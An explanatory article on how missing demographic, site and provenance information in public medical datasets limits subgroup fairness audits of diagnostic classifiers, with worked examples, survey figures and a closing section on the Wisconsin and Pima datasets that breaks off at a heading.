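# Missing demographic and provenance information in public medical datasets, and what it does to fairness audits of diagnostic classifiers

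## What a subgroup audit needs from a dataset

A diagnostic classifier is a program that uses a patient's measurements or images to predict whether a disease is present. A subgroup audit compares the classifier's errors across groups of patients, such as women and men, because a classifier that works well on average can still work badly for some groups.

Many developers build and test classifiers on public medical datasets, which are patient records that a hospital or research group has put online. People who download these datasets have usually never met the patients or visited the hospital, so an audit can use only the records and their metadata. Metadata is the information that accompanies each record or the whole dataset, such as age, sex, race, hospital, scanner and date.

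### How developers train and test a classifier

In the simplest case, a public dataset is a table with one row per patient. Most columns hold measurements, and one holds the diagnosis. A developer sets some rows aside and gives the rest to a learning algorithm, which adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the recorded diagnoses as closely as possible. The developer then runs the classifier on the rows set aside and counts its errors. The procedure is the same for X-rays or tissue slides, with pixels in place of measurements.

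Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same population as its training patients, while external validation uses patients from a different place, period or setting. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through an external validation of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The validation tested the model on 894 later patients, recruited from 2015 to 2019. The tumour was malignant in 434 of these women.

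ADNEX outputs a probability, so someone has to choose a decision threshold, the probability at or above which a result counts as positive. Clinicians often use 10% and consider women at or above it for more extensive surgery. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every one performed on a malignant tumour. At that threshold, the 894 women divide as follows.

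| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result (10% or above) | 414 | 164 |
| Negative result (below 10%) | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier correctly flags, here 414 of 434, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears, here 296 of 460, or 0.64. A higher threshold would reduce the number of women with false alarms, here 164, but would usually miss more cancers.

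The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; ADNEX reached 0.91. Because the AUC depends only on ranking, it can be high even when the probabilities themselves are useless. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold.

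The AUC does not measure calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% probability of disease turn out to have it, and likewise for every other probability. ADNEX did less well on calibration, as 23% more women had malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

### Three fairness criteria

An auditor can calculate any of these measures for one group at a time. It is less obvious which of them ought to come out equal. Fairness researchers mostly work with three criteria, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare*, set out for medical use. Write $A$ for the patient's group, $Y=1$ for a patient who has the disease, $R$ for the probability that the classifier outputs, and $\hat{Y}=1$ for a positive result. For any two groups $a$ and $b$:

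- Equal rates of positive results (also "independence" or "demographic parity") means that the same share of each group tests positive:

  $$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

- Equal error rates ("separation" or "equalized odds") means that sensitivity and specificity are the same in each group. The formula has to hold both for patients with the disease ($y=1$) and for patients without it ($y=0$):

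  $$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b)$$

- Equal calibration ("sufficiency") means that a given probability corresponds to the same actual risk in each group, for every value $r$:

  $$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=b)$$

Suppose a useful but imperfect classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups, but prevalence (the share of people who have the disease) is higher in one. A larger share of that group will test positive, and a larger share of its positive results will be correct. When prevalence differs, then, a classifier with equal error rates can't also have equal rates of positive results or equally reliable positive results. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version for probability scores. They showed that scores calibrated within each group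 can have the same average in both groups, for people with the disease and also for people without it, only if prevalence is the same or prediction is perfect.

Equal rates of positive results are an odd target for diagnosis. Chen and colleagues note that if kidney failure is more common among a clinic's Black patients, equalizing the rates can leave more of those patients undiagnosed. Choosing between equal error rates and equal calibration is harder, and the choice affects how to read an audit. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor, tested on representative data, will generally have different sensitivities in groups that differ in prevalence or in their mix of cases. For instance, if one group's patients tend to come in with milder disease, their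 scores run lower and a shared threshold misses more of them.

A gap in sensitivity is a reason to look for a cause, but it does not by itself show that the classifier is at fault. Changing the decision threshold can also widen or close the gap, which is why RSNA's *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias*, a summary of advice from a team of radiologists and computer scientists, recommends that researchers and vendors document the thresholds they used.

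### How an average hides a group

Take 1,000 patients who have a disease. Group A has 900 of them, and the classifier's sensitivity in that group is 0.92. Group B has the other 100, and there the sensitivity is 0.62. The classifier flags 828 patients in group A and 62 in group B, so that

$$\text{overall sensitivity} = \frac{900 \times 0.92 + 100 \times 0.62}{1000} = \frac{890}{1000} = 0.89$$

The classifier misses 8% of the sick patients in group A and 38% of those in group B, but someone who sees only its overall sensitivity of 0.89 would have no reason to suspect a problem. The overall figure weights each group by its share of the sick patients. Group B makes up a tenth of them, so its 30-point deficit lowers the total by 3 points. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.89 in both groups would have the same overall figure.

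The same arithmetic applies to products on the market. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 64 published sensitivity values for Lunit Insight CXR, a program that reads chest X-rays. The values averaged 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients on average. Sensitivity among women could therefore be as low as 66% without changing the overall figure. This is a lower bound calculated from the averages, not a measurement of the program's performance in women, though auditors have measured gaps in other chest X-ray classifiers.

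### What an auditor has to know about the patients

To find the 0.62 in the example, an auditor needs a group label for each patient. Group totals are not enough, because an auditor who knows only that a tenth of the diseased patients belong to group B cannot work out how many of the 110 missed patients were in that group. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products and found 392 that gave the number of patients by sex, age or race and ethnicity. Only 77 of those also gave the product's results for the groups. Readers of the other 315 cannot tell how well the product worked in each group. To examine combinations, such as older women, the auditor needs each patient's age and sex labels in the same row.

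Each group also needs enough diseased patients and enough healthy ones. Sensitivity depends only on the diseased and specificity only on the healthy, so a group of several thousand people can still be too small if only a few of them have the disease. The number needed depends on the precision wanted. For one tuberculosis example, Walston and colleagues arrived at about 139 diseased patients of each sex. Even large studies can have too few cases. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. Among women with no specified ethnicity, sensitivity was 6 points lower with the AI reader than with human readers alone, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 12.7 points lower to 0.6 points higher, which is compatible with either a real deficit or none.

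Trustworthy diagnoses matter just as much, because an audit counts every disagreement with the recorded diagnosis as a classifier error. If doctors have tended to overlook a disease in group B, the dataset will list some sick members of that group as healthy. A classifier that correctly flags them will be scored as producing false positives, while one that repeats the doctors' oversight will be scored as correct. *TRIAGE*, an overview of how to assess clinical AI models, describes both distortions, and good group labels correct neither. It helps if the dataset documents how doctors reached each diagnosis, whether by biopsy, by a panel of specialists, by following the patient for some years, or from a billing code.

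Finally, the auditor needs to know when the data were collected and at which site (hospital, clinic or community). Without this information, nobody can tell whether a test counts as external validation or which patients its results apply to. Site can also be confounded with group membership. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large collection of tumour samples from many institutions, the tissue slides from the University of Chicago differed from the rest in stain intensity. According to Chen and colleagues, Chicago was also the only site with a greater prevalence of patients of African ancestry. If the dataset had no site column, an auditor comparing racial groups across the atlas's slides could easily mistake an effect of staining for an effect of race.

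An audit also needs to know when the data were recorded. When American hospitals switched from the ICD-9 disease codes to ICD-10, the number of recorded opioid-related hospital stays jumped, so a classifier tested on data from before and after the switch would appear to change when only the coding had. Carey reports in *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias* that the radiologists behind the RSNA advice also want datasets to include the scanner's brand and model, the imaging view, and whether the patient was an inpatient.

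An auditor needs to know how patients were selected for the dataset, as well as the site and period it covers. If a hospital scans members of group B only once they are very ill, their disease will be easier to spot, and the audit will show a higher sensitivity for group B than the classifier would reach in an ordinary clinic. Pfohl and colleagues warn that subgroup comparisons may be invalid under this kind of selection unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked. Those assumptions are hard to defend if the auditor doesn't know which hospital the data came from.

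### Race, ethnicity, ancestry, skin tone, sex and gender

A column headed "race" can hold several different things. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) distinguishes the concept from how it was measured, and an auditor needs to know both.

| Variable | What it describes | How it usually gets into a record |
|---|---|---|
| Race | A social and political category whose boundaries change with country and period | The patient picks from a list, or a staff member judges by appearance |
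| Ethnicity | A shared national, cultural or historical background | The patient picks from a list, which in many US datasets offers only "Hispanic or Latino" and "Not Hispanic or Latino" |
| Ancestry | Descent, or where a person's forebears came from | Genetic tests or family history |
| Skin tone | The colour of the skin itself | A colour chart or an optical instrument |
| Sex | Bodily characteristics such as chromosomes and reproductive anatomy | An entry in the medical record, often dating from birth |
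| Gender | A person's identity as a woman, a man or something else | The patient's own statement |

Skin tone, ancestry and race overlap, and people often use one in place of another, but the variable an audit needs depends on what it is checking. Devices that shine light through or onto the skin can give different readings depending on pigmentation, so an audit of such a device needs skin tone, for which race is a rough substitute. For a classifier that predicts mutations in a tumour, the relevant variable is ancestry. If the concern is that some patients get worse care because of how others see and treat them, the audit needs race, because a genetic test doesn't measure how a patient is seen.

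Broad categories can also hide differences between the groups they combine. Mutations in the EGFR gene guide the choice of drugs for lung cancer. The Cancer Genome Atlas includes 528 patients with lung adenocarcinoma, of whom 8 identified as Asian, and 3 of those 8 had an EGFR mutation. The PIONEER study enrolled 1,482 Asian patients with the same cancer and found EGFR mutations in 51.4% of them. The frequency differed among the Chinese, Vietnamese, Filipino, Indian and other groups, which the study recorded separately instead of under a single "Asian" label.

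There is no agreed list of demographic categories. The RSNA advises against merging race with ethnicity, or sex with gender, but US federal policy now combines race and ethnicity. The 1997 federal standard had two separate questions for them, with five categories for race. The 2024 revision has one question with seven categories, including a new one for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin.

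The 2024 revision of the US race and ethnicity categories is in doubt. In May 2026 the Census Bureau went back to the 1997 categories for its main annual survey, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). In September, officials proposed a census that would stop asking about race, Wang (2026) reported in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*. A patient of Lebanese descent counts as White under the 1997 definitions and as Middle Eastern or North African under the 2024 ones. An auditor who pools two American datasets therefore has to find out which definitions each hospital used before comparing sensitivity between groups.

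## How demographic and origin information goes missing

Most of the public medical datasets that reviewers have examined don't include race, and many also lack age, sex or the name of a hospital. Different kinds of missing information prevent auditors from answering different questions. Auditors can fill only some of these gaps by going back to the source.

| Kind of gap | What the auditor finds | What the auditor cannot find out |
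|---|---|---|
| Absent attribute | No column for the characteristic | Whether errors differ between the groups at all |
| Constant attribute | The same value for every patient | How the classifier performs in any other group |
| Missing values | A column with blanks or placeholders | Whether results for the labelled patients hold for the rest |
| Coarse or wrong categories | A full column that merges groups or puts patients in the wrong one | How large a gap is, and which group it affects |
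| Metadata lost in copying | Images and diagnoses without the original's other columns | Anything that only those columns could answer |
| Unknown origin | No traceable hospital, period or method of selection | Which patients the results apply to, and whether the test counts as external validation |

### Examples of each gap

A dataset that omits one demographic attribute may still let auditors compare groups by others. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes an audit on five large public datasets. All five include sex and age, but only MIMIC and CheXpert, two American collections of chest X-rays, also include race. The auditors could therefore compare women with men in all five datasets but racial groups in only two. The Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, which is widely used in machine-learning courses, has no demographic columns.

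When an attribute is constant across a dataset, the auditor knows who the patients were but has no other group to compare them with. In the Pima diabetes dataset, for example, all the patients are women of Pima descent. Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021) describe two more cases in *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*. MED-NODE, a Dutch set of 170 photographs, includes only White participants. All 200 images in PH², a Portuguese set, show skin of type II or III on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Breast cancer datasets often include only women. In *Disparities in the Demographic Composition of The Cancer Imaging Archive*, Dulaney and Virostko (2024) found that only two of 15 breast cancer studies with demographic data included men.

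An attribute that is the same for every patient in a dataset is still worth knowing. Someone who tests a classifier on MED-NODE can report that the result applies to White patients, which they couldn't do if the dataset had no information on ethnicity. But MED-NODE gives ethnicity once for the whole dataset, not for each image, so the information is lost when someone copies the images without the description.

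Some attributes are recorded but hardly vary. Wen and colleagues found 2,436 skin images with a known Fitzpatrick type, of which ten showed type V and one showed type VI. Even if that one image showed a cancer, an auditor could only calculate a sensitivity of 0% or 100% for type VI.

Missing values leave a column only partly usable. In PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian set of 2,298 smartphone photographs, Wen and colleagues' counts imply that ethnicity is available for 1,415 images and blank for 883. Researchers often drop incomplete records. The auditors who used the five imaging datasets dropped every image missing the patient's sex or age, and in MIMIC and CheXpert they also dropped every image missing the patient's race.

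Excluding records with missing demographic data does little harm if the gaps occur at random, but they may not. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, note that hospitals find it especially hard to collect race and ethnicity in critical care. If very sick patients are more likely to have missing data, an audit that excludes incomplete records leaves out many patients with the most advanced disease, and its sensitivity figures may not hold for them.

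A demographic column can also mislead when every value is filled in. Tsalidis and Shen work with CHoRUS, which is building a dataset from the records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients at several US hospitals. All the hospitals use the two federal ethnicity options, but some add over 100 subcategories. Some offer "multiracial" as a single choice, while others let patients tick every category that applies. To compare groups across all the hospitals, an auditor has to merge categories until they match those of the least detailed hospital. A patient who ticked both Black and Asian is then counted only as multiracial.

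A copy of a dataset can lack columns that the original had. MedMNIST is a set of medical image collections converted to the simple format of general computer-vision benchmarks. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) reports that the conversion left out patients' age, gender and race, as well as the devices that took the images. MedMNIST is otherwise well maintained, with version control and a permanent identifier. In this case, an auditor can at least look for the missing columns in the source collections.

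Missing demographic and origin information can't be recovered if nobody can trace the source. SD-260, with 20,600 images, accounts for almost a fifth of the skin images that Wen and colleagues reviewed, yet they found no country of origin or patient count for it. Some of its images came from DermQuest, an online atlas that has since shut down. The popular stroke and diabetes tables on Kaggle, a dataset-sharing site, have a similar problem.

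Datasets of unclear origin multiplied early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19* reports that almost 70% of the papers it covers used public databases. AI researchers had usually assembled these from images in publications, without detailed patient information. Alderman, Charalambides and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing transparency gaps in publicly available COVID-19 datasets*, later found unacknowledged old chest X-rays of children in some COVID-19 datasets. If the COVID-19 images in such a dataset come from adults and the comparison images from children, a classifier can score well by telling adults from children. Age would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the dataset for reasons unrelated to the disease. An auditor who knew the patients' ages or the source of the images would spot this quickly.

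### How hospitals record race and ethnicity

Information can be lost at every step between admitting a patient and downloading the dataset. Race and ethnicity are often missing or wrong from the start. Tsalidis and colleagues collect the American evidence, including studies in which clerks assigned patients a race based on surname or appearance. Staff are often reluctant to ask because they fear the question will seem intrusive or offensive. In one study, 28% of respondents were uncomfortable giving this information to a clerk or administrator.

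Race and ethnicity are often missing from patient records. One New York City health system had neither on file for 57.9% of its 2.5 million patients. In two large American research databases, about a quarter of records had an entry such as "Unknown" or "Declined to Answer". A program that looks only for empty cells would not count these entries as missing.

Even when a record includes race or ethnicity, patients often disagree with the entry. Tsalidis and colleagues cite a small survey at two New York City clinics, in which 33% of respondents at one and 22% at the other described their race or ethnicity differently from the clinic's records. In another study, 66.5% of patients who entered their own race and ethnicity chose different categories from those in their health record. These figures come from different settings and vary too much to give a general error rate.

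The errors are more common for some groups than for others. In one study of patients admitted to two different hospitals, White and Black patients usually had the same race on file at both, but agreement was very low for every other category. Other researchers found low agreement between administrative records and self-reports for Pacific Islander, Asian and Native American patients. An audit that compares Black with White patients therefore has more reliable labels than one that compares Native American with White patients.

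Recording errors tend to make a real gap look smaller. Take again the 900 sick patients of group A, with a sensitivity of 0.92, and the 100 of group B, with 0.62. Suppose staff record 30 of group B's patients as A and 35 of group A's patients as B. A third of the 105 patients with a B label are then in the wrong group. If the recording errors have nothing to do with the classifier's errors, the audit finds

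$$\text{sensitivity in recorded B} = \frac{70 \times 0.62 + 35 \times 0.92}{105} = 0.72$$

$$\text{sensitivity in recorded A} = \frac{865 \times 0.92 + 30 \times 0.62}{895} = 0.91$$

The audit reports a gap of 19 points, but the true gap is 30. Because group B is much smaller than group A, staff made a third of group B's labels wrong by misrecording fewer than 4% of group A's patients as group B. Auditors most often suspect problems in small groups, which are also the easiest to contaminate in this way.

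### Legal limits, de-identification and upload choices

Hospitals in some countries may never collect race. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, treats racial or ethnic origin as a special category of data that organisations may process only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent. France is stricter than most. Its Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may not rest on ethnic origin or race. An auditor cannot get race labels from a hospital that never recorded them, even if the hospital is willing to help.

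Hospitals that do hold the information have to de-identify records before publishing them, by removing whatever could reveal who a patient is. American hospitals can follow a checklist in the privacy rule of HIPAA, the main US health privacy law. The checklist requires removing names, record numbers, dates more exact than the year, most places smaller than a state, and exact ages above 89, but not sex, race or ethnicity. A hospital that removes only what the checklist requires would lose detail about when and where the data were collected, but keep most of the patient information a subgroup audit needs.

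Hospitals and researchers often remove more than that. Some do so to protect privacy, since a rare combination of traits can identify a person, but others may just not have selected an option to keep the data. The Cancer Imaging Archive, the largest public repository of cancer scans, de-identifies images during upload and lets contributors keep sex, age and ethnic group, but most of its studies include none of these. Dulaney and Virostko suggest keeping them by default.

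Dulaney and Virostko suspect that much of the missing information exists. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded many of the studies in the archive, and it requires researchers to report the race, ethnicity and sex of the people they enrol. Dulaney and Virostko propose asking contributors for these reports. However, the reports contain only totals for each study, and a subgroup audit needs a label for each scan.

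Metadata also goes missing because it takes effort to collect. Wen and colleagues note that collecting it requires time and approvals, and that in 2021 there was no agreed list of items a skin-image dataset should include.

### What the "Copycats" study found on Kaggle and Hugging Face

Kaggle and Hugging Face let anyone upload a dataset, including a copy of someone else's. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues studied how people share and document medical images on such sites. They used Papers with Code, an index of machine-learning research, to select the ten most cited datasets in each of three fields: general images, text and medicine. For each dataset, they recorded the original host, the licence and the other platforms that carried it. They also automatically extracted the documentation on Kaggle and Hugging Face and compared its categories with those of Datasheets, a proposed template for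 describing a dataset's purpose, contents and collection.

Researchers use the ISIC archive, a large collection of skin-lesion images, to build melanoma classifiers. A search in May 2024 found 640 datasets related to ISIC on Kaggle and another 27 on Hugging Face. The official competition datasets take up 38 gigabytes, while the versions on Kaggle take up 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times as much. Some of these versions add useful information, such as lesion outlines, but several popular ones, with around 13,000 downloads, omit the original source or the licence.

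Other datasets had spread in the same way. Kaggle held 350 datasets related to BraTS, a collection of brain tumour scans, and 24 related to the mammography dataset INBreast. One person had uploaded INBreast "as a backup". Some titles were wrong. A dataset called "ACDC lung" contained heart images, apparently because two unrelated medical datasets share the abbreviation ACDC. One of the ten versions of PAD-UFES-20 contained images from ISIC, so an auditor who trusted the title would have attributed the results to the wrong patients.

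People who copy medical datasets often keep only the images and diagnoses, which are all a developer needs to train a classifier. This can remove age, sex and the patient identifier, which links several images to one person. Without the identifier, a developer can't make sure that a patient's images are all in the training set or all in the test set. The classifier may then recognise patients it was trained on, which inflates its test results. Only six of the ten original medical datasets clearly provided an identifier for each case. To check the copies, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues often had to download the whole dataset and look through the files.

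The sites' own documentation tools did not reliably prevent missing information. Kaggle calculates a "usability" score for each dataset and uses it to rank search results, but some datasets with a score of 100% still had problems, and a provenance entry could be as vague as "uses internet sources". Hugging Face had more structured documentation overall, but uploaders don't have to fill it in, and one copy of MIMIC-CXR there had no description or reference. PhysioNet, which hosts the original MIMIC-CXR, has editors who check each submission and can send it back if the expected metadata are missing.

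*Copycats* shows that metadata disappear when datasets are copied. However, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues looked at a small number of famous datasets and did not calculate the share of copies that had lost age, sex or hospital. They also did not contact Kaggle or Hugging Face. A missing age column in a copy is a reason for an auditor to look for the original, which may well have one.

### How common the gaps are in public datasets

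Reviewers have counted gaps in public datasets, published validation studies and regulatory files, but these counts measure different things. A survey of public datasets shows whether an outsider could carry out an audit. Researchers who publish a validation study may hold complete hospital records but not report results by group, and a manufacturer may have given a regulator more than the regulator makes public.

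Wen and colleagues (2021) published the first systematic review of public skin cancer datasets. They found 21 that anyone could download, with 106,950 images in all. In *Medical imaging data science competitions should report dataset demographics*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Garin, Parekh and Sulam (2023) examined 23 competitions, in which teams build the most accurate classifier they can from the same data. Kennedy, in *AI In Medical Imaging May Amplify Biases, Inequities*, reports that 61% of the data lacked demographic information such as race, age and sex, which would be 14 of the 23 if the figure counts competitions. None of the 23 had evaluated the entries for bias.

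Later surveys are larger. Alderman and colleagues searched the medical literature and Google Dataset Search for datasets that developers had used to build AI for COVID-19, and analysed 192. In April 2023, Dulaney and Virostko went through all the studies in The Cancer Imaging Archive, 179 of which involved human patients. In *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 249 competitions (241 according to their methods section) held between 2018 and 2023, comprising 458 tasks. Two people independently checked each competition, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

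| Survey | What it counted | Sex | Age | Race or ethnicity | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 106,950 skin images in 21 datasets | 77.5% of images | 76.4% of images | Ethnicity 1.3%, Fitzpatrick type 2.1% of images | Country given for 14 of 21 datasets |
| Dulaney and Virostko | 179 studies of cancer scans | 43% | 42% | Race 30%, ethnicity 25% | Not counted |
| Alderman and colleagues | 192 COVID-19 datasets | Under 25% | 43% | Under 25% | Country given for 48% |
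| Reinke and colleagues | 458 competition tasks | 30% | 5% in detail, another 26% in part | No figure | Scanner or other device missing for 43% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because Wen and colleagues counted images, while Dulaney and Virostko counted studies. A few large, well-documented collections can raise the total when images are counted, and more than half of Wen and colleagues' images came from datasets in the ISIC archive. Dulaney and Virostko's figures may be slightly low because their total of 179 studies includes eight they had set aside for covering non-cancerous conditions or several types of cancer.

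Reinke and colleagues checked whether competition organisers had described the patients. Organisers could pass by stating, for example, that 52% of the patients were men, without giving each patient's sex. Others might have included a complete column for sex in the data but never mentioned it. The survey also covered much more than diagnosis, as only 21% of the tasks were classification and 39% involved outlining an organ or tumour. The survey is good evidence of poor documentation in medical imaging, but weaker evidence about how many diagnostic datasets an auditor could use.

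Poor documentation and choices made at upload fit the gaps found in the surveys better than legal limits on collecting race do. Those limits can't be the main cause, because sex is missing from most of the competition tasks and cancer studies too, and hospitals routinely record it. Reinke and colleagues also found US data in 70% of the tasks, and most studies in The Cancer Imaging Archive come from the United States.

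The share of studies in The Cancer Imaging Archive that reported sex, age, race or ethnicity rose significantly between 2011 and 2023. But *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets*, a more recent review, identified 54 skin-image datasets in 132 papers and still found that few of the datasets reported skin type.

### How often validation studies report groups

Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products, which reported patients' sex more often than the public datasets do. Excluding studies of breast, prostate and other sex-specific conditions, 366 of 453 gave the number of women and men, but only 59 of those also gave results for each sex. In the other 307, the researchers evidently knew each patient's sex, so they could have published the comparison.

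Many studies gave an average age, which doesn't show how many patients were in each age band. Only 79 gave the number of patients in two or more bands. Another 27 gave results by age band but no patient numbers, so a reader can't tell whether a poor result in the over-80s comes from 500 people or from five.

Only 45 of the 545 studies gave a breakdown of their patients by race or ethnicity, and 12 of those acknowledged that their patients mostly belonged to one group. Just eight studies gave both the breakdown and the product's performance in each group. Walston and colleagues found no good evidence that newer studies were more likely to report results by group. The odds rose by an estimated 4% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Funding from the product's manufacturer made no detectable difference either.

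Ophthalmology shows a similar lack of progress. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* covers 268 studies published between June 2020 and June 2023. Of these, 122 reported sex and 96 reported race, ethnicity or ancestry. The share reporting race, ethnicity or ancestry was 46% in 2020, 24% in 2021, 44% in 2022 and 35% in 2023. These shares are far above the 8% in radiology, though the radiology review covered only commercial products and required patient numbers for at least two groups.

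### What regulators make public

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for most of the AI devices it authorises. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices from 1995 to 2023. Only 31 of the summaries (4.5%) gave demographic characteristics, and 127 gave the locations of the test sites. For more than four in five devices, a doctor could not use the summary to check whether the manufacturer had tested the product at hospitals like their own. Fewer than half of the summaries gave the number of patients or scans in the test.

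Demographic reporting improved in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the summaries of all 168 devices that the FDA authorised that year. Of these summaries, 43.5% reported sex and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity. An earlier review had found race or ethnicity reported for 3.6% of the devices authorised up to 2023. These figures don't show how well the devices worked for each group, and only 29.2% of the 2024 summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity even for all patients combined.

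A research letter by Krista Chen, Joseph Ross and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in July 2025, compared the FDA's summaries of 24 dementia devices with journal articles on the same products. Most of the devices measure the volume of brain structures. For 12 of them, the team found no information about the training or validation data in either place, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Limited Demographic Data Transparency Found in Evidence Supporting FDA-Authorized AI Devices*.

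For the others, journal articles described validation data for ten devices, giving patients' ages for eight and sex for seven, but race and ethnicity for none. The FDA's summaries described validation data for only two devices, giving race and ethnicity for one and age for neither. These counts depend partly on what reviewers accept as a description of the data. *Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosis and Management of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract on the same number of devices, reports descriptions of training data in journal articles for eight of them, while the letter reports five.

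*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* reports that none of the radiology AI products approved by Japan's regulator, the PMDA, has published results by age, sex or ethnicity, and no package insert gives results for individual hospitals. Three products have results by scanner manufacturer. One of them, a program that finds lung nodules, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines, and its false positives ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient depending on the manufacturer.

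## The Wisconsin breast cancer and Pima diabetes datasets

Beginners in machine learning often practise on two small collections of medical data from around 1990. One describes cells from breast lumps at a hospital in Wisconsin, and the other gives test results for women from the Pima, a Native American community in Arizona. An auditor can't compare racial groups in either, because the Wisconsin data doesn't record race and the women in the diabetes data are all Pima.

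"The Wisconsin dataset" can mean either of two files, which people easily confuse.

| | Wisconsin Original | Wisconsin Diagnostic | Pima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 699 cases | 569 cases | 768 women |
| Measurements | Nine scores from 1 to 10 for the appearance of cells | 30 measurements of cell nuclei, computed from images | Eight, including glucose, body mass index and age |
| Outcome | Benign or malignant | Benign or malignant | Diabetes or no diabetes |
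| Age | No column | No column | 21 or over, given for each woman |
| Sex | No column | No column | Female for everyone |
| Race or ethnicity | No column | No column | Pima heritage for everyone |
| Missing values | In one column | None | Disguised as zeros |

### Two files from one doctor's patients

William Wolberg, a physician at the University of Wisconsin Hospitals in Madison, supplied the cases for both Wisconsin files. The cells came from fine needle aspirates, samples that a doctor draws from a lump with a thin needle.

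The older file is *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original)* (1992), from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, an online archive at the University of California, Irvine, of datasets for testing algorithms. Each of its 699 cases has only a sample number, a diagnosis and nine scores for features such as the thickness of cell clumps, the uniformity of cell size and the amount of cell division. One column, "bare nuclei", has some missing values.

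Wolberg reported the cases in eight batches, starting with 367 in January 1989 and ending with 86 in November 1991. The table no longer has batch labels, but its description gives each batch's size and date. If the rows are still in their original order, an auditor could recover the batches by counting rows, and then check whether a classifier's errors changed over time. But the dates show when Wolberg reported the cases, and he may have seen the patients earlier.

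The description also includes a log of corrections, which few public datasets have. The first batch originally had 369 cases, but the maintainers removed two, one apparently because it had no underlying record. In two other cases they changed a score from 0 to 1, presumably because the scale starts at 1. These changes are too few to affect an audit, but without the log nobody could tell the corrected scores from the original ones.

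The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995) replaced the scores with measurements that a computer made from images of the cells. Wolberg created it with Olvi Mangasarian and Nick Street. The program measured ten properties of each nucleus, such as its radius, area and smoothness. For each image, the file gives each property's mean, standard error and "worst" value (the mean of the three largest). These 30 values, an ID number and the diagnosis make up the file's 32 columns. Of the 569 cases, 357 are benign and 212 malignant.

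The creators looked for a few measurements that would separate the malignant cases from the benign ones, and chose three of the 30. When the cases are plotted on those three measurements, a flat plane puts most malignant cases on one side and most benign cases on the other. Simple algorithms therefore do well on the dataset, which makes it a convenient exercise.

An auditor can use either file to calculate a classifier's overall sensitivity and specificity, or to check whether it tends to miss cancers with small nuclei or evenly shaped cells. Neither file shows whether the classifier misses more cancers in younger women, Black women or men. Knowing the hospital helps only a little, because the auditor still can't tell which patients belonged to which group. Someone with access to the hospital's old records might be able to use the ID numbers to find the patients' ages, but people who download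 the files can't.

### What "no missing values" means

The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists "No" under its standard question "Has Missing Values?" for the Diagnostic file. This is true of the table itself, where all 18,208 cells (569 rows by 32 columns) contain a value.

The repository's answer is misleading about the patients, because it counts missing values only in columns that exist. The hospital presumably knew each patient's age, but the file has no age column, so no ages are counted as missing. Nayak and Panicker (2026) are clearer in *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models for breast cancer detection*, which reports that the file has no missing values but also that it does not include age or ethnicity.

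Both Wisconsin files lack the same information about patients. Judged only by missing values, the Diagnostic file looks more complete, because the Original file has missing values in one of its cell scores.

### How FanFAIR scored the Diagnostic file

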